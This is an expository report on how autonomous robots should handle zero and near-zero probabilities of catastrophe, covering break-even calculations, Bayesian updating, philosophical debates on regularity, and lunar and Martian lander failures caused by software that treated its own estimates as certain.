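# Zero and Near-Zero Probabilities of Catastrophe in Robots That Must Decide on Almost No Data

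## The decision and the words needed to discuss it

An autonomous robot sometimes has to decide whether to take an action that will very probably go well but could destroy the robot or kill someone. The standard method in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. For rare disasters, the hard part is estimating the probability. The designers may have only a handful of past cases, none of which ended badly, and these may be consistent with both a one in a thousand and a one in twenty chance of disaster. The robot's choice can depend on which figure it uses. Statisticians, philosophers and roboticists have all worked on this problem, and they sometimes use different words for the same things.

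Planetary rovers are a clear example. Signals between Earth and Mars take too long for a human to steer, so a rover has to judge much of the ground for itself. Endo, Taniai and Ishigami (2024) point out in *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* that loose, fine-grained soil is more dangerous to a rover than visible rocks, because the wheels slip in it and can dig in until the rover is permanently stuck. NASA's Opportunity rover was stuck in the sand of Purgatory Dune for more than six weeks before it got free.

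### The crossing and its break-even point

In a simpler example, a robot can reach its goal either by crossing ground that might give way or by taking a slow but safe detour. A successful crossing is worth 10 units to the robot's owners, the detour is worth 0, and losing the robot because the ground gives way is worth −250. Robots of the same model have already made 20 comparable crossings without a failure. A run of n past trials in which the catastrophe did not occur is called a failure-free record, and here n is 20.

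The expected value of an action is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Write p for the chance of losing the robot. Then:

Expected value of crossing = 10(1 − p) − 250p = 10 − 260p

Expected value of the detour = 0

The two are equal when 10 − 260p = 0, which gives p = 10/260, or about 3.8%. This is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. The robot should cross if p is lower than this and go round if it is higher. For any gain G and loss L, measured from a safe alternative worth 0, the break-even probability is G/(G + L), so it shrinks quickly as L grows. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 250, for example because a person was standing below the slope, it would be about one in ten thousand.

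Expected value is the usual starting point, though some other decision rules don't use p. Under expected value, the decision depends only on whether p is above or below 3.8%.

Twenty successful crossings are too few to settle the question. If each crossing carries the same risk p, independent of the others, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, when p is 2%, and about 36% when p is 5%. A clean record would be unsurprising in either case, but the expected value of a crossing is 4.8 at 2% and −3 at 5%.

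### Frequencies, beliefs and Bayes' rule

So far p has meant only "the chance of losing the robot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes several concepts of probability, two of which matter for the crossing.

On the frequency view, a probability is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. In its simplest form it is a tally, which for the crossing is 0 out of 20, so the probability is zero. Small tallies are coarse because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, n trials can only produce frequencies in steps of 1/n. With 20 trials the possible values are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. The break-even figure of 3.8% falls between the first two, so a single failure would have changed the decision from "cross" to "go round". A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Many frequentists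 therefore define probability as the value the frequency would approach if the trials went on for ever, which avoids the coarseness, but no one can observe that value.

Frequencies also depend on which cases go into the class. The robot's designers could count all 20 comparable crossings, only those on a similar slope, or only those made after rain, and each class may have its own frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class to make it more relevant leaves even fewer trials in it.

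On the other view, a probability is a degree of belief: it measures how confident an agent is, or ought to be, given what it knows. A degree of belief can attach to one particular crossing that nobody will ever repeat. It has to start somewhere, though. The prior is the probability an agent holds before it takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the one it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from the first to the second. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

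P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* works this out for a drug test, and the same figures work for a ground sensor. Suppose a survey has found that 3% of the patches in a region hide a hole that would swallow the robot. The robot's radar raises an alarm over 95% of the holes and 10% of the solid patches. Before the scan, the robot's prior for a hole is 3%, just under the break-even point, so it should cross. Out of 1,000 patches, 30 hide a hole and 970 are solid. On average, the alarm goes off over 28.5 of the holes and 97 of the solid patches. If the alarm goes off, the posterior for a hole is therefore 28.5 divided by 125.5, or 22.7%. A hole is still less likely than a false alarm, but its probability is now well above the break-even point, so the robot should take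 the detour.

The rule can also be written using odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. Evidence multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The radar alarm has a ratio of 95 to 10, so it raises the odds of a hole more than ninefold. The 20 clean crossings have a ratio of only about 1.9 as evidence for a p of 2% over a p of 5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) adds that people who disagree about the prior can often still agree about the likelihoods, so the rule shows where they disagree. Two engineers might accept the same error rates for the radar and the same log of crossings and still end on opposite sides of 3.8% because they started from different priors. A survey supplied the prior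 in the radar example, but no one has surveyed the doubtful ground.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

The crossing involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation in the world. For example, the wheels grip a little differently on every run, even over identical soil. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. Whether there is a cavity under the crust is a fixed fact, but the robot does not know it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the words come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge, and warns that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the model in use. A coin toss usually counts as aleatory, but knowing the coin's exact position and spin would remove most of the uncertainty, so that part could also be called epistemic.

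Engineers try to measure aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separately. Endo and colleagues train several neural networks of the same design from different starting points, and each network predicts an average amount of wheel slip and a spread around it. They take the average of the spreads as the aleatory uncertainty and the disagreement among the predicted averages as the epistemic uncertainty. For walking robots, *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) keeps the estimated properties of the terrain and the epistemic uncertainty in separate layers of the map, because unfamiliar terrain and bad terrain are related but distinct.

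Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data will remove can fail. The proof uses two places and one hidden fact, which is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. Every observation at the first place is a coin flip independent of the hidden fact, while an observation at the second equals the hidden fact. An agent that gathers data only at the first place learns nothing about the hidden fact, however much data it gathers, even though one observation at the second would reveal it.

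The doubtful ground may well be like this. If all 20 crossings took place in dry weather, the robot might learn almost nothing about how the crust behaves when wet from another thousand dry crossings, but one push with a probe after rain could be enough to find out. Young also proves that some kinds of training can shrink disagreement among networks to zero without reducing epistemic uncertainty, which is a reason to be cautious about measures like the one Endo and colleagues use.

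### What makes an outcome a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe is a usually irreversible outcome that is bad enough to outweigh the gains from many successful actions. In the crossing example, losing one robot cancels the gains from 25 successes.

Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares three sharper definitions that philosophers and economists have offered. Martin Peterson counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value is at or below some threshold. For Ralph Keeney, when two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the more concentrated one is more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with the events before it. These definitions try to capture a distinction people already make in ordinary speech. The regional governor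 called the Kaprun train accident in Austria, which killed 155 people, a catastrophe, but few would use the word for the 552 deaths on the country's roads in 2010.

A large loss does not by itself require a new kind of reasoning. Once the designers have entered −250 for the lost robot, the expected-value formula treats it like any other number, and Stefánsson observes that the formula gives no special treatment to outcomes below a threshold. In practice, losing the robot is different because nobody can undo the loss and the robot cannot learn from it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) defines catastrophes as irreparable errors and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

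This is a problem for the usual way machines learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially work by trying everything. A robot that discovers soft ground by sinking into it won't make another crossing where it could use what it learned. Other robots of the same model might use the lesson if the first one managed to send its data before it sank, but that would still be a loss of 250 for one data point.

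### Known and unknown probabilities

Everything above treats p as a number that exists and that someone might know. This is reasonable for some hazards. Astronomers, for example, can calculate with good confidence the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and Stefánsson calls such a risk quantitative. Other hazards fall into three categories, in which people know progressively less: they can only compare likelihoods ("at least as probable as drawing the one yellow ball out of ten"), they know only that the catastrophe is possible, or they have not thought of it at all. Economists often use "risk" when probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are unknown, a distinction that goes back to Frank Knight in 1921. In this report, "severe uncertainty" means that the probabilities are unknown.

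The crossing lies somewhere between the two. The record rules out some values of p. If p were 50%, for example, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about one in a million. But the record comes nowhere near fixing p to within a few percent, and the decision depends on differences of that size.

LaValle (2020), in *9.2.2 Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, treats robot planning as a game against nature and gives the robot two ways to model nature. In the probabilistic model, the robot has enough observations to estimate how often each event occurs, and it picks the action with the lowest expected cost. In the nondeterministic model, it has no idea what nature will do, so it assumes the worst and picks the action whose worst possible cost is lowest. The two models can lead to different choices. In LaValle's example, with three actions and three possible events, worst-case reasoning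 selects the first action. Minimizing expected cost selects the second action when the events have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, but the first when they are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10.

Under the worst-case model, the robot takes the detour, because the worst result of crossing is −250 and the worst result of the detour is 0. It would still take the detour after 20,000 clean crossings, because the model ignores past crossings. LaValle's *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020) uses the example of a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros to illustrate this drawback. The cheque might bounce, so someone who reasons from the worst case takes the euro, even if the friend is rich and reliable.

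LaValle adds that for almost any worst-case choice, one can find a prior that would have led to the same choice. For the cheque, that prior has to make it nearly certain that the cheque will bounce. For the crossing, any p above 3.8% is enough. So a designer who prefers the worst-case model because it needs no probabilities builds a robot that behaves, at this crossing, exactly like one whose designer assumed such a p.

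Working systems often fall between the two models. The off-road planner in *ProTrav* (2026) has a coefficient for uncertainty about the terrain, which someone has to set. At 0 the planner uses the plain expected cost, and at 1.645 it plans for a cost at the one-sided 95% confidence level. After twenty crossings, the robot's designers have some idea what nature will do, but they lack the reliable statistics that the probabilistic model assumes.

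Whoever specifies such a robot must first work out what a probability of zero means and where the software may already contain one. They must then estimate p from a record without failures and check whether a low estimate reflects firm ground or only sparse data. Next they choose a decision rule, and after that they decide when the robot is sure enough to cross and when it should stop, look or ask first.

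## What a probability of zero can mean

A probability of zero removes the catastrophe from the crossing calculation. If p is 0, the expected value of crossing is 10, and it would still be 10 if the loss were a million times larger. The robot's designers need to know where a zero came from before relying on it, because only some zeros justify ignoring the catastrophe.

### Five sources of a zero

Some outcomes are logically impossible. No patch of ground is both solid and not solid, so the robot can safely ignore that combination. Few engineering claims are like this. "A wheel cannot sink into concrete" may be true, but it depends on facts about concrete and on whether the surface is concrete.

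An outcome can also be possible and still have probability zero, because it is one exact point in a continuous range. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) gives the example of a dart whose chance of landing in any region of a board is proportional to the region's area. A central strip 1/n as wide as the board has a probability of 1/n. The line down the exact middle lies inside every such strip, so its probability is below 1/n for every n, and the only ordinary number left is zero. Mathematicians call hitting that line a measure-zero event. The dart has to land somewhere, and every other vertical line also has probability zero, so an event of probability zero happens on every throw. A robot can nearly always ignore one exact value, but it can't ignore a range of values, because their total probability may be large. An example is every load above 40 kg, if any of them would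 break the crust.

A zero may mean only that nobody has seen the outcome yet. The record of 0 failures in 20 crossings is an example. It would be unsurprising even if p were 5%, so it is not a good reason for the robot to ignore the catastrophe.

Designers can also leave an outcome out of the model. So far, the calculation includes only two outcomes of the crossing, the robot getting across and the ground giving way. A boulder that the robot's vibrations might shake loose has no assigned probability, but leaving it out affects the total exactly as a probability of zero would. Omitting the boulder doesn't make it less dangerous, so the robot can't safely ignore it either.

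Finally, a zero may be a small positive probability that someone rounded down on purpose. Whether that is safe depends on the stakes. With a person below the slope, the break-even probability was about one in ten thousand, so a robot that treated every probability below one in a thousand as zero would accept some risks almost ten times the break-even level.

### Why evidence cannot move a zero

A zero also responds to evidence differently from a small number. Let H be a hypothesis with a prior of 0, and let E be any evidence with a probability above 0. Then:

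P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

"H and E" can only be true if H is true, so its probability is no higher than P(H), which is 0. Since P(E) is positive, the posterior, P(H and E)/P(E), is also 0. That posterior is the prior for the next piece of evidence, so by the same argument the next posterior is 0 too.

Suppose the designers tell the robot that the region has no hidden holes. The robot then gives a hole a prior probability of zero and treats every radar alarm as false. After a hundred alarms in a row over the same patch, it would still put the expected value of crossing at 10.

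The likelihoods can also produce a zero probability. If the designers had assumed that the radar detects every hole, a single scan without an alarm would lower the probability of a hole from 3% to 0, and no later alarm could raise it.

Log odds make it easier to see how far zero is from a small number. The log odds of a probability P, in decibels, are 10 × log₁₀(P/(1 − P)). On this scale, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio becomes addition. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a prior of 0.0001, which is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, giving −20 decibels, or a probability of about 1%.

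For the robot, suppose the prior for a hole is one in a million:

- The prior is −60 decibels.
- Each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which adds about 9.8 decibels.
- The break-even probability of 3.8% is about −14 decibels.

After four alarms the robot is at −20.9 decibels and should still cross. After five it is at −11.1, a probability of about 7%, and should take the detour. These figures assume that the radar's errors are independent, so that a fifth alarm is as informative as the first. A robot with a prior of one in a billion starts at −90 decibels and needs eight alarms before it should take the detour. With a prior of one in a trillion, it needs eleven. The log odds fall without limit as the probability approaches zero, so zero has no position on the scale, and no finite number of alarms is enough for a robot with a prior of zero.

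### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the principle that no proposition should be given a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. The name comes from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, shortly before the Battle of Dunbar, in which he begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's own example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He recommends giving it a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because a probability of zero would stay at zero even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

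Cromwell's rule is most useful to an agent that can collect evidence before it acts. With a prior of one in a million, the robot needs five alarms before it decides not to cross. If it has time for only one scan, it will cross whether its prior is one in a million or zero. The rule lets the robot learn about the hole, but it doesn't specify how large the prior should be, and a robot's decision depends mostly on the size of the prior when it decides only once.

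### Whether 0 and 1 are probabilities at all

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer. Probabilities can be converted to odds or log odds and back without losing information. On the ordinary scale, 0.99999 looks very close to 1, but in log odds it is 10 decibels from 0.9999 and infinitely far from 1. Distance in log odds measures the evidence needed to move from one probability to another, so complete certainty would take infinitely strong evidence. Yudkowsky adds that even a die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it could land on its edge or a meteor could hit it.

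The standard reply is that probability theory needs both 0 and 1. By convention, the probabilities of a complete set of exclusive possibilities add up to 1. A die might not show a number from 1 to 6, but it certainly either will or won't. Zero then follows from the rule for adding probabilities. As Easwaran shows, a contradiction can't overlap with any proposition A, so the probability of "A or a contradiction" is P(A) plus the probability of the contradiction. But "A or a contradiction" is equivalent to A, so the contradiction must have a probability of zero.

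Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says that theorists would have to rederive the theorems that assume probabilities add up to 1, and that a special symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered" would restore the total. He would prefer a theory without such symbols, but he doesn't provide one in the post. His argument from log odds shows how much evidence certainty would take, which the proof above already established for zero, but it doesn't show that probabilities of 0 and 1 have no place in the theory. His claim agrees with Cromwell's rule as advice about holes, dice and other facts about the world, but it is unfinished as a proposal about the mathematics.

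The special symbol is still useful to an engineer. The robot's designers could add a third entry, "something else", beside "hole" and "solid ground", and give it a probability of 1%. But to update that entry when the radar raises an alarm, the robot needs to know how often the radar would do so if "something else" were true, and no one can measure that for a hazard no one has described.

### The case for regularity

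In philosophy, regularity is the requirement that every possible event have a probability above zero. "Possible" can mean logically possible, or possible given how the world works. Easwaran defines an event as possible for an agent if the agent is not certain that it won't happen. He examines four arguments for regularity and rejects them all.

Two of them concern learning, and both go back to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. An agent that gives a possible hypothesis a probability of zero will never believe it, whatever the evidence, as in the proof above. The agent also can't update on evidence that had a probability of zero, because the formula divides by zero.

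Easwaran answers that the formula is not the only way to define a conditional probability. Other definitions, discussed below, allow an agent to update on evidence that had probability zero, and the posterior can then take any value from 0 to 1, even for a hypothesis that started at zero. If the agent could never observe such evidence, Easwaran argues, it is not stubborn for failing to respond to it.

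This is a good answer for the dart, since only an infinitely precise measurement could show that it had hit the exact middle. It is a much weaker answer for the robot, because radar alarms are ordinary evidence with a positive probability, and they bear directly on whether there is a hole. A robot with a prior of zero for the hole will attribute every alarm to something else. Easwaran argues against the claim that every possibility needs a positive probability, and a single exact point is enough to refute that. The argument from learning still holds for any hazard that ordinary evidence could reveal.

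Another argument for regularity is that zero should distinguish the impossible from the merely unlikely. If a dart hitting the exact middle and a contradiction both get probability 0, they wrongly appear equally likely. Easwaran replies that an agent's beliefs include a set of possibilities as well as a probability for each event, and this set contains the dart hitting the exact middle but no contradictions. Conditional probabilities can also record the difference. Given that either the dart hit the exact middle or 2 + 2 = 5, it is certain that the dart hit the exact middle.

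Philosophers still dispute whether this gives a complete ranking. Thong (2023) offers a counterexample to Easwaran's proposal and to similar ones by Bruno de Finetti and Alan Hájek in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*. Thong argues that these proposals correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but get some other comparisons wrong. *Not staying regular?* (Thong, 2025) shows that four claims, each of which he finds at least plausible or others have defended, can't all be true. The first is that rational degrees of belief are ordinary real numbers. The second is that these numbers, together with the relations between sets, settle which events an agent considers more likely. The other two are a principle about conditional confidence and a claim about how agents may rank the events in an infinite lottery.

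The remaining argument concerns betting. An agent that gives a possible event a probability of zero should find it acceptable to give away a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, even though it might lose £1 and can't gain anything. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) generalises this with what it calls an almost-Dutch book, a set of bets that can lose money but can't make any. An agent can also assign a probability of zero implicitly. Suppose it gives 50% to each of two propositions, A and B, where B can't be true without A but A could be true without B. This implies a probability of zero for "A without B". The agent will sell a £10 bet on A for £5 and buy a £10 bet on B for £5. It breaks even if both are true or both are false, and loses £10 if A is true and B is false.

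A robot's software could contain the same hidden zero. If it assigns a 3% probability to the crust cracking and also 3% to the crust cracking and trapping the robot, it implicitly assigns zero to the crust cracking without trapping the robot.

Easwaran answers the betting argument by denying that an expected value of exactly zero makes a bet fair. A higher expected value is a reason to prefer one act, but when two acts have the same expected value, something else can decide between them, such as the fact that one can lose but never win. He does not try to give a full theory of how to break such ties.

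Easwaran also discusses a more alarming version, due to Timothy Williamson, in which someone who gives a proposition a probability of 1 should accept a penny in exchange for being tortured if it turns out to be false. Easwaran objects that this argument would also rule out probabilities slightly below 1. For any finite loss, the bet is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is below the break-even point, whether that chance is zero or very small. If the bet seems mad in both cases, replacing the zero with a tiny positive number does not fix the problem.

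### The case against regularity

Continuous ranges are the main difficulty for regularity. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. Continuing this way puts every outcome with a positive probability on a single list. A continuous range has more points than even an infinite list can hold, so most of its points must have probability zero. Easwaran notes that this affects real science as well as idealised darts. Measurements leave a range of possible values for a physical constant, and a scientist who can't rule out any exact value in that range still can't give every one a positive probability.

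In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or undefined. A robot with a finite list of hazards avoids some of these because its model contains only a few possibilities, but it assigns no probability to anything off the list.

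Defenders of regularity often turn to infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argues that these don't help. In his example, two fair coins are each tossed once a second forever. One coin starts at second 1 and the other at second 2.

1. Let x be the probability that the first coin lands heads on every toss. The second coin has the same chance of doing so, since only the starting time differs.
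2. Let z be the probability that the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first. These tosses happen at the same moments as the second coin's, so this probability also matches the second coin's, and x = z.
3. For the first coin to land heads every time, it needs one extra head at the start. That has a probability of 1/2, so x = z/2.

Together these give x = x/2, so x must be 0. The steps use only ordinary algebra, which infinitesimals also obey, so x can't be an infinitesimal either.

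Critics reject the first or second step. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues that a corrected version of the argument refutes a basic property of shifts, the moves that slide a sequence of tosses along by one place, and leaves regularity intact. His *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019) concerns whether the two infinite runs have the same structure. Williamson's defenders reply that the sets representing the runs may differ in structure, but the physical runs are alike in every way that should matter. To keep x above zero, we therefore have to accept that two fair coins can have different chances of landing heads for ever just because one started a second later. This position is consistent, but it is a lot to accept just to avoid a zero that has no practical consequences.

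Accepting zeros also causes problems. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, discusses a lottery with one equally likely ticket for every whole number. Each ticket must have probability zero, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. The mathematician Lester Dubins imagined an agent that sees a number and gives 50% to its having come from this lottery and 50% to its having come from a source that gives every number some positive probability. Whichever number appears, Bayes' rule lowers the lottery's probability from 50% to 0. The agent can work this out in advance, so it gives the lottery 50% while knowing that any number it sees will lower that to 0. Howson considers this a genuine inconsistency and proposes a rule that forbids the lottery but still permits probability spread over a continuous range. *Fair infinite lotteries, qualitative probability,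 and regularity* argues instead that such lotteries are no more troubling than probability spread evenly over a continuous range, and it defends a weak form of regularity that concerns comparisons between events, not their numerical probabilities.

### Three repairs

The repairs all try to keep a possible event distinct from an impossible one when no positive real number is small enough for it.

The version with infinitesimals usually relies on the hyperreals, a number system that Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. It contains both the real numbers and infinitesimals, and the usual rules of arithmetic apply to all of them. The dart can then have a probability ε of hitting the exact middle, where ε is above zero but below every 1/n. Hájek objects that such probabilities are "ineffable", since nobody can say which infinitesimal belongs to which event. Easwaran develops this objection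 further. If an agent's beliefs depend on its physical state, and real numbers describe that state completely, then some function must turn those numbers into degrees of belief. Standard set theory can't prove that a function from real numbers to infinitesimal hyperreals exists without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran concludes that physical agents don't have hyperreal beliefs about ordinary matters. He grants that someone could reject his assumptions about physics or the mind, but thinks they would need a better reason than wanting to save regularity.

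Pruss, in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, finds a similar problem with any approach that uses regular probability comparisons, which rank every possible event as more probable than an impossible one. The existence of such comparisons implies a weak version of the axiom of choice that is strong enough to prove that a ball can be taken apart and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original.

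A different repair, Karl Popper's, takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by dividing one unconditional probability by another. It requires only that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B). If P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A given B), so the agent can still assign a probability to A given B. The designers would have to supply that probability, because division can't produce it.

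Lexicographic probabilities consist of several probability functions arranged in order. The first represents what the agent believes now. The agent uses a later function only when the evidence has a probability of zero under all the earlier ones. To update, the agent discards every function that assigned the evidence a probability of zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

Suppose the robot's first function makes it certain that the patch is solid, and its second makes it certain that there is a hole. If the robot pushes a probe through the crust, which can't happen on solid ground, it discards the first function and becomes certain of the hole. But if the radar raises an alarm, the robot keeps the first function, because solid ground sets off the alarm 10% of the time, and it still gives the hole a probability of zero. Infinitesimal priors have the same problem, because an alarm multiplies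 the odds of a hole by 9.5, and 9.5 times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal. Easwaran makes this point against those who defend regularity with hyperreals. A prior of one in a million would let the robot respond to ordinary evidence, but none of these repairs does.

### A catastrophe that expected value leaves out

The repairs can affect a choice between two acts. Suppose the robot can reach its goal along a ridge or through a valley, and success is worth 10 either way. On the ridge, a wind from exactly north would tip the robot over the edge, but a wind from any other direction would do nothing. The valley is safe in any wind, and all wind directions are equally likely.

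| Route | Wind from any other direction | Wind from exactly due north | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 10 | −250 | 10 |
| Valley | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Exactly due north is one point in a continuous range, so its probability is zero. The expected value of the ridge is 1 × 10 + 0 × (−250) = 10, the same as the valley's. It would still be 10 if the loss were 250 million. A program that broke ties by taking the first route on its list would choose the ridge.

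Either of two simple additions would lead it to choose the valley. One is dominance, the rule that an agent should take an act that is at least as good as the alternative in every possible case and better in at least one. The other is lexicographic probabilities, which compare the routes under one probability function at a time. Under the first function, the routes tie at 10. The second function puts all its probability on a wind from due north, so the ridge gets −250 and the valley 10. Infinitesimals give the same answer, since the ridge is worth 10 − 260ε, slightly less than 10.

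This protection disappears as soon as the safe route is worth even slightly less than the risky one. If the valley is a little longer and worth only 9.99, the ridge ranks higher under the first function and the comparison stops there. The ridge also ranks higher with infinitesimals, because 260ε is smaller than 0.01. Dominance can't rank the two routes, because the ridge is now better in every wind except one. A tie-break is therefore a poor safeguard against a zero that the designers entered by mistake. If the true chance of losing the robot on the ridge were 5%, the ridge would be worth −3, but the robot would still take it for an apparent gain of 0.01.

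### What matters to a machine with finite precision

A real robot can't observe a wind from exactly due north. As Howson points out, every physical measurement stops after a finite number of digits, so it picks out an interval, not a point. If the robot's sensor reads in whole degrees, "north" covers one degree out of 360, with a probability of about 0.28%. If wind from anywhere in that band would tip the robot, the ridge is worth 10 − 260/360, or about 9.28. Ordinary expected value is then enough to show that the robot should choose the valley, even when the valley is worth only 9.99. The practical task is to find out how wide the dangerous band is.

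The disputes about darts and endless coin tosses therefore have little bearing on the robot's design. The robot will never toss a coin forever, and any finite run of heads has a positive probability, even if a computer might store a very small probability as 0. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) observes that infinite tosses and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice. He argues that ordinary probabilities can handle the cases that do come up, if we choose them to preserve "enough" regularity.

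In a finite model, the designers can give every state they consider possible a positive probability. The argument from learning supports doing so, and the mathematical objections to regularity don't apply. The designers still have to choose the sizes of those probabilities, and they should check the likelihoods for zeros as well as the priors. These steps don't help with an outcome missing from the model, such as the falling boulder, because it has no entry to which they could assign a positive probability.

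## Finding the zeros built into a robot's software and model

Designers can give every hazard on their list a positive probability and still build a robot that treats one of them as impossible. The zero may come from a rounding step, an incomplete list of object types, or code that discards odd readings. None of these is written as a probability, so a reviewer who checks only the priors will miss them. The largest hidden assumption is often that the safety analysis contains no mistakes.

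### Readings the software discards

Many robots estimate their position or height by predicting what a sensor should read next, comparing that with the actual reading and correcting the estimate. Because sensors sometimes produce nonsense, many designs include a gate, a rule that discards any reading too far from the prediction. A typical gate rejects readings more than about three standard deviations from the prediction, where a standard deviation is the usual size of the errors the software expects. If the errors follow a bell curve and the software has their size right, the gate discards only about 0.3% of good readings.

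A large gap between a sensor reading and the prediction can mean that either one is wrong. The gate always rejects the reading, which amounts to assuming that the prediction cannot be wrong. When the prediction is wrong, every true reading falls outside the gate, and the software discards the evidence that could correct the prediction.

The Japanese company ispace lost a Moon lander this way in April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, and the altitude measured by its sensor, which SpaceNews identifies as a laser rangefinder, rose sharply. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude readings from then on. It eventually estimated the altitude as zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

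ispace had included the gate deliberately, to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed. But the company changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately reproduce the terrain on the new route. This account comes from a company press release, which doesn't explain how a 3 km cliff led to a 5 km error. It does blame the company's own software, though, which makes it easier to believe.

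Removing the gate would not have been a good solution either, because a lander needs protection against a faulty rangefinder without rejecting readings from a working one. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down, and this time traced the problem to the rangefinder hardware. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that, according to company officials, the software fixes from the first mission had worked.

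The usual fix is to count rejected readings. A single wild reading is probably a glitch, but ten in a row that agree with each other are hard to explain as glitches. If 1% of readings are independent glitches, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. After a set number of rejections, the software discards its old estimate and starts again from the measurements (re-initialisation). A sensor with a permanent fault can also give consistent readings, so the software needs a second source of information to tell a faulty sensor from a wrong estimate.

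A well-designed filter also increases its estimate of its own error while it runs without measurements, which widens the gate. Suppose a lander's predicted altitude has a standard deviation of 100 m and the gate is set at three standard deviations. The gate will reject a reading 3 km from the prediction. If the standard deviation grows by 10 m every second, the gate will admit such a reading after 90 seconds, unless the software has permanently switched the sensor off.

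### Doubting the wrong part of the calculation

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software accepted an impossible altitude. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives the findings of the inquiry that he chaired:

1. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a warning flag, and for as long as the flag stayed up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of which way the lander was pointing ended up about 165 degrees out, almost upside down.
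2. The radar altimeter then switched on and worked correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would have become a height of −3.9 km.
3. The software compared the radar with its own estimates, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so the software then used the radar anyway.
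4. Because the calculated height was negative, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off about 3.7 km above the ground. The lander hit the surface at roughly 150 m/s.

HAKUTO-R rejected a true reading and Schiaparelli accepted an absurd result, but the designers of both had prepared for a faulty altimeter and not for a faulty estimate. Tolker-Nielsen writes that Schiaparelli's checks treated the estimated orientation as "perfect", which amounts to giving the estimate a probability of 1 of being correct.

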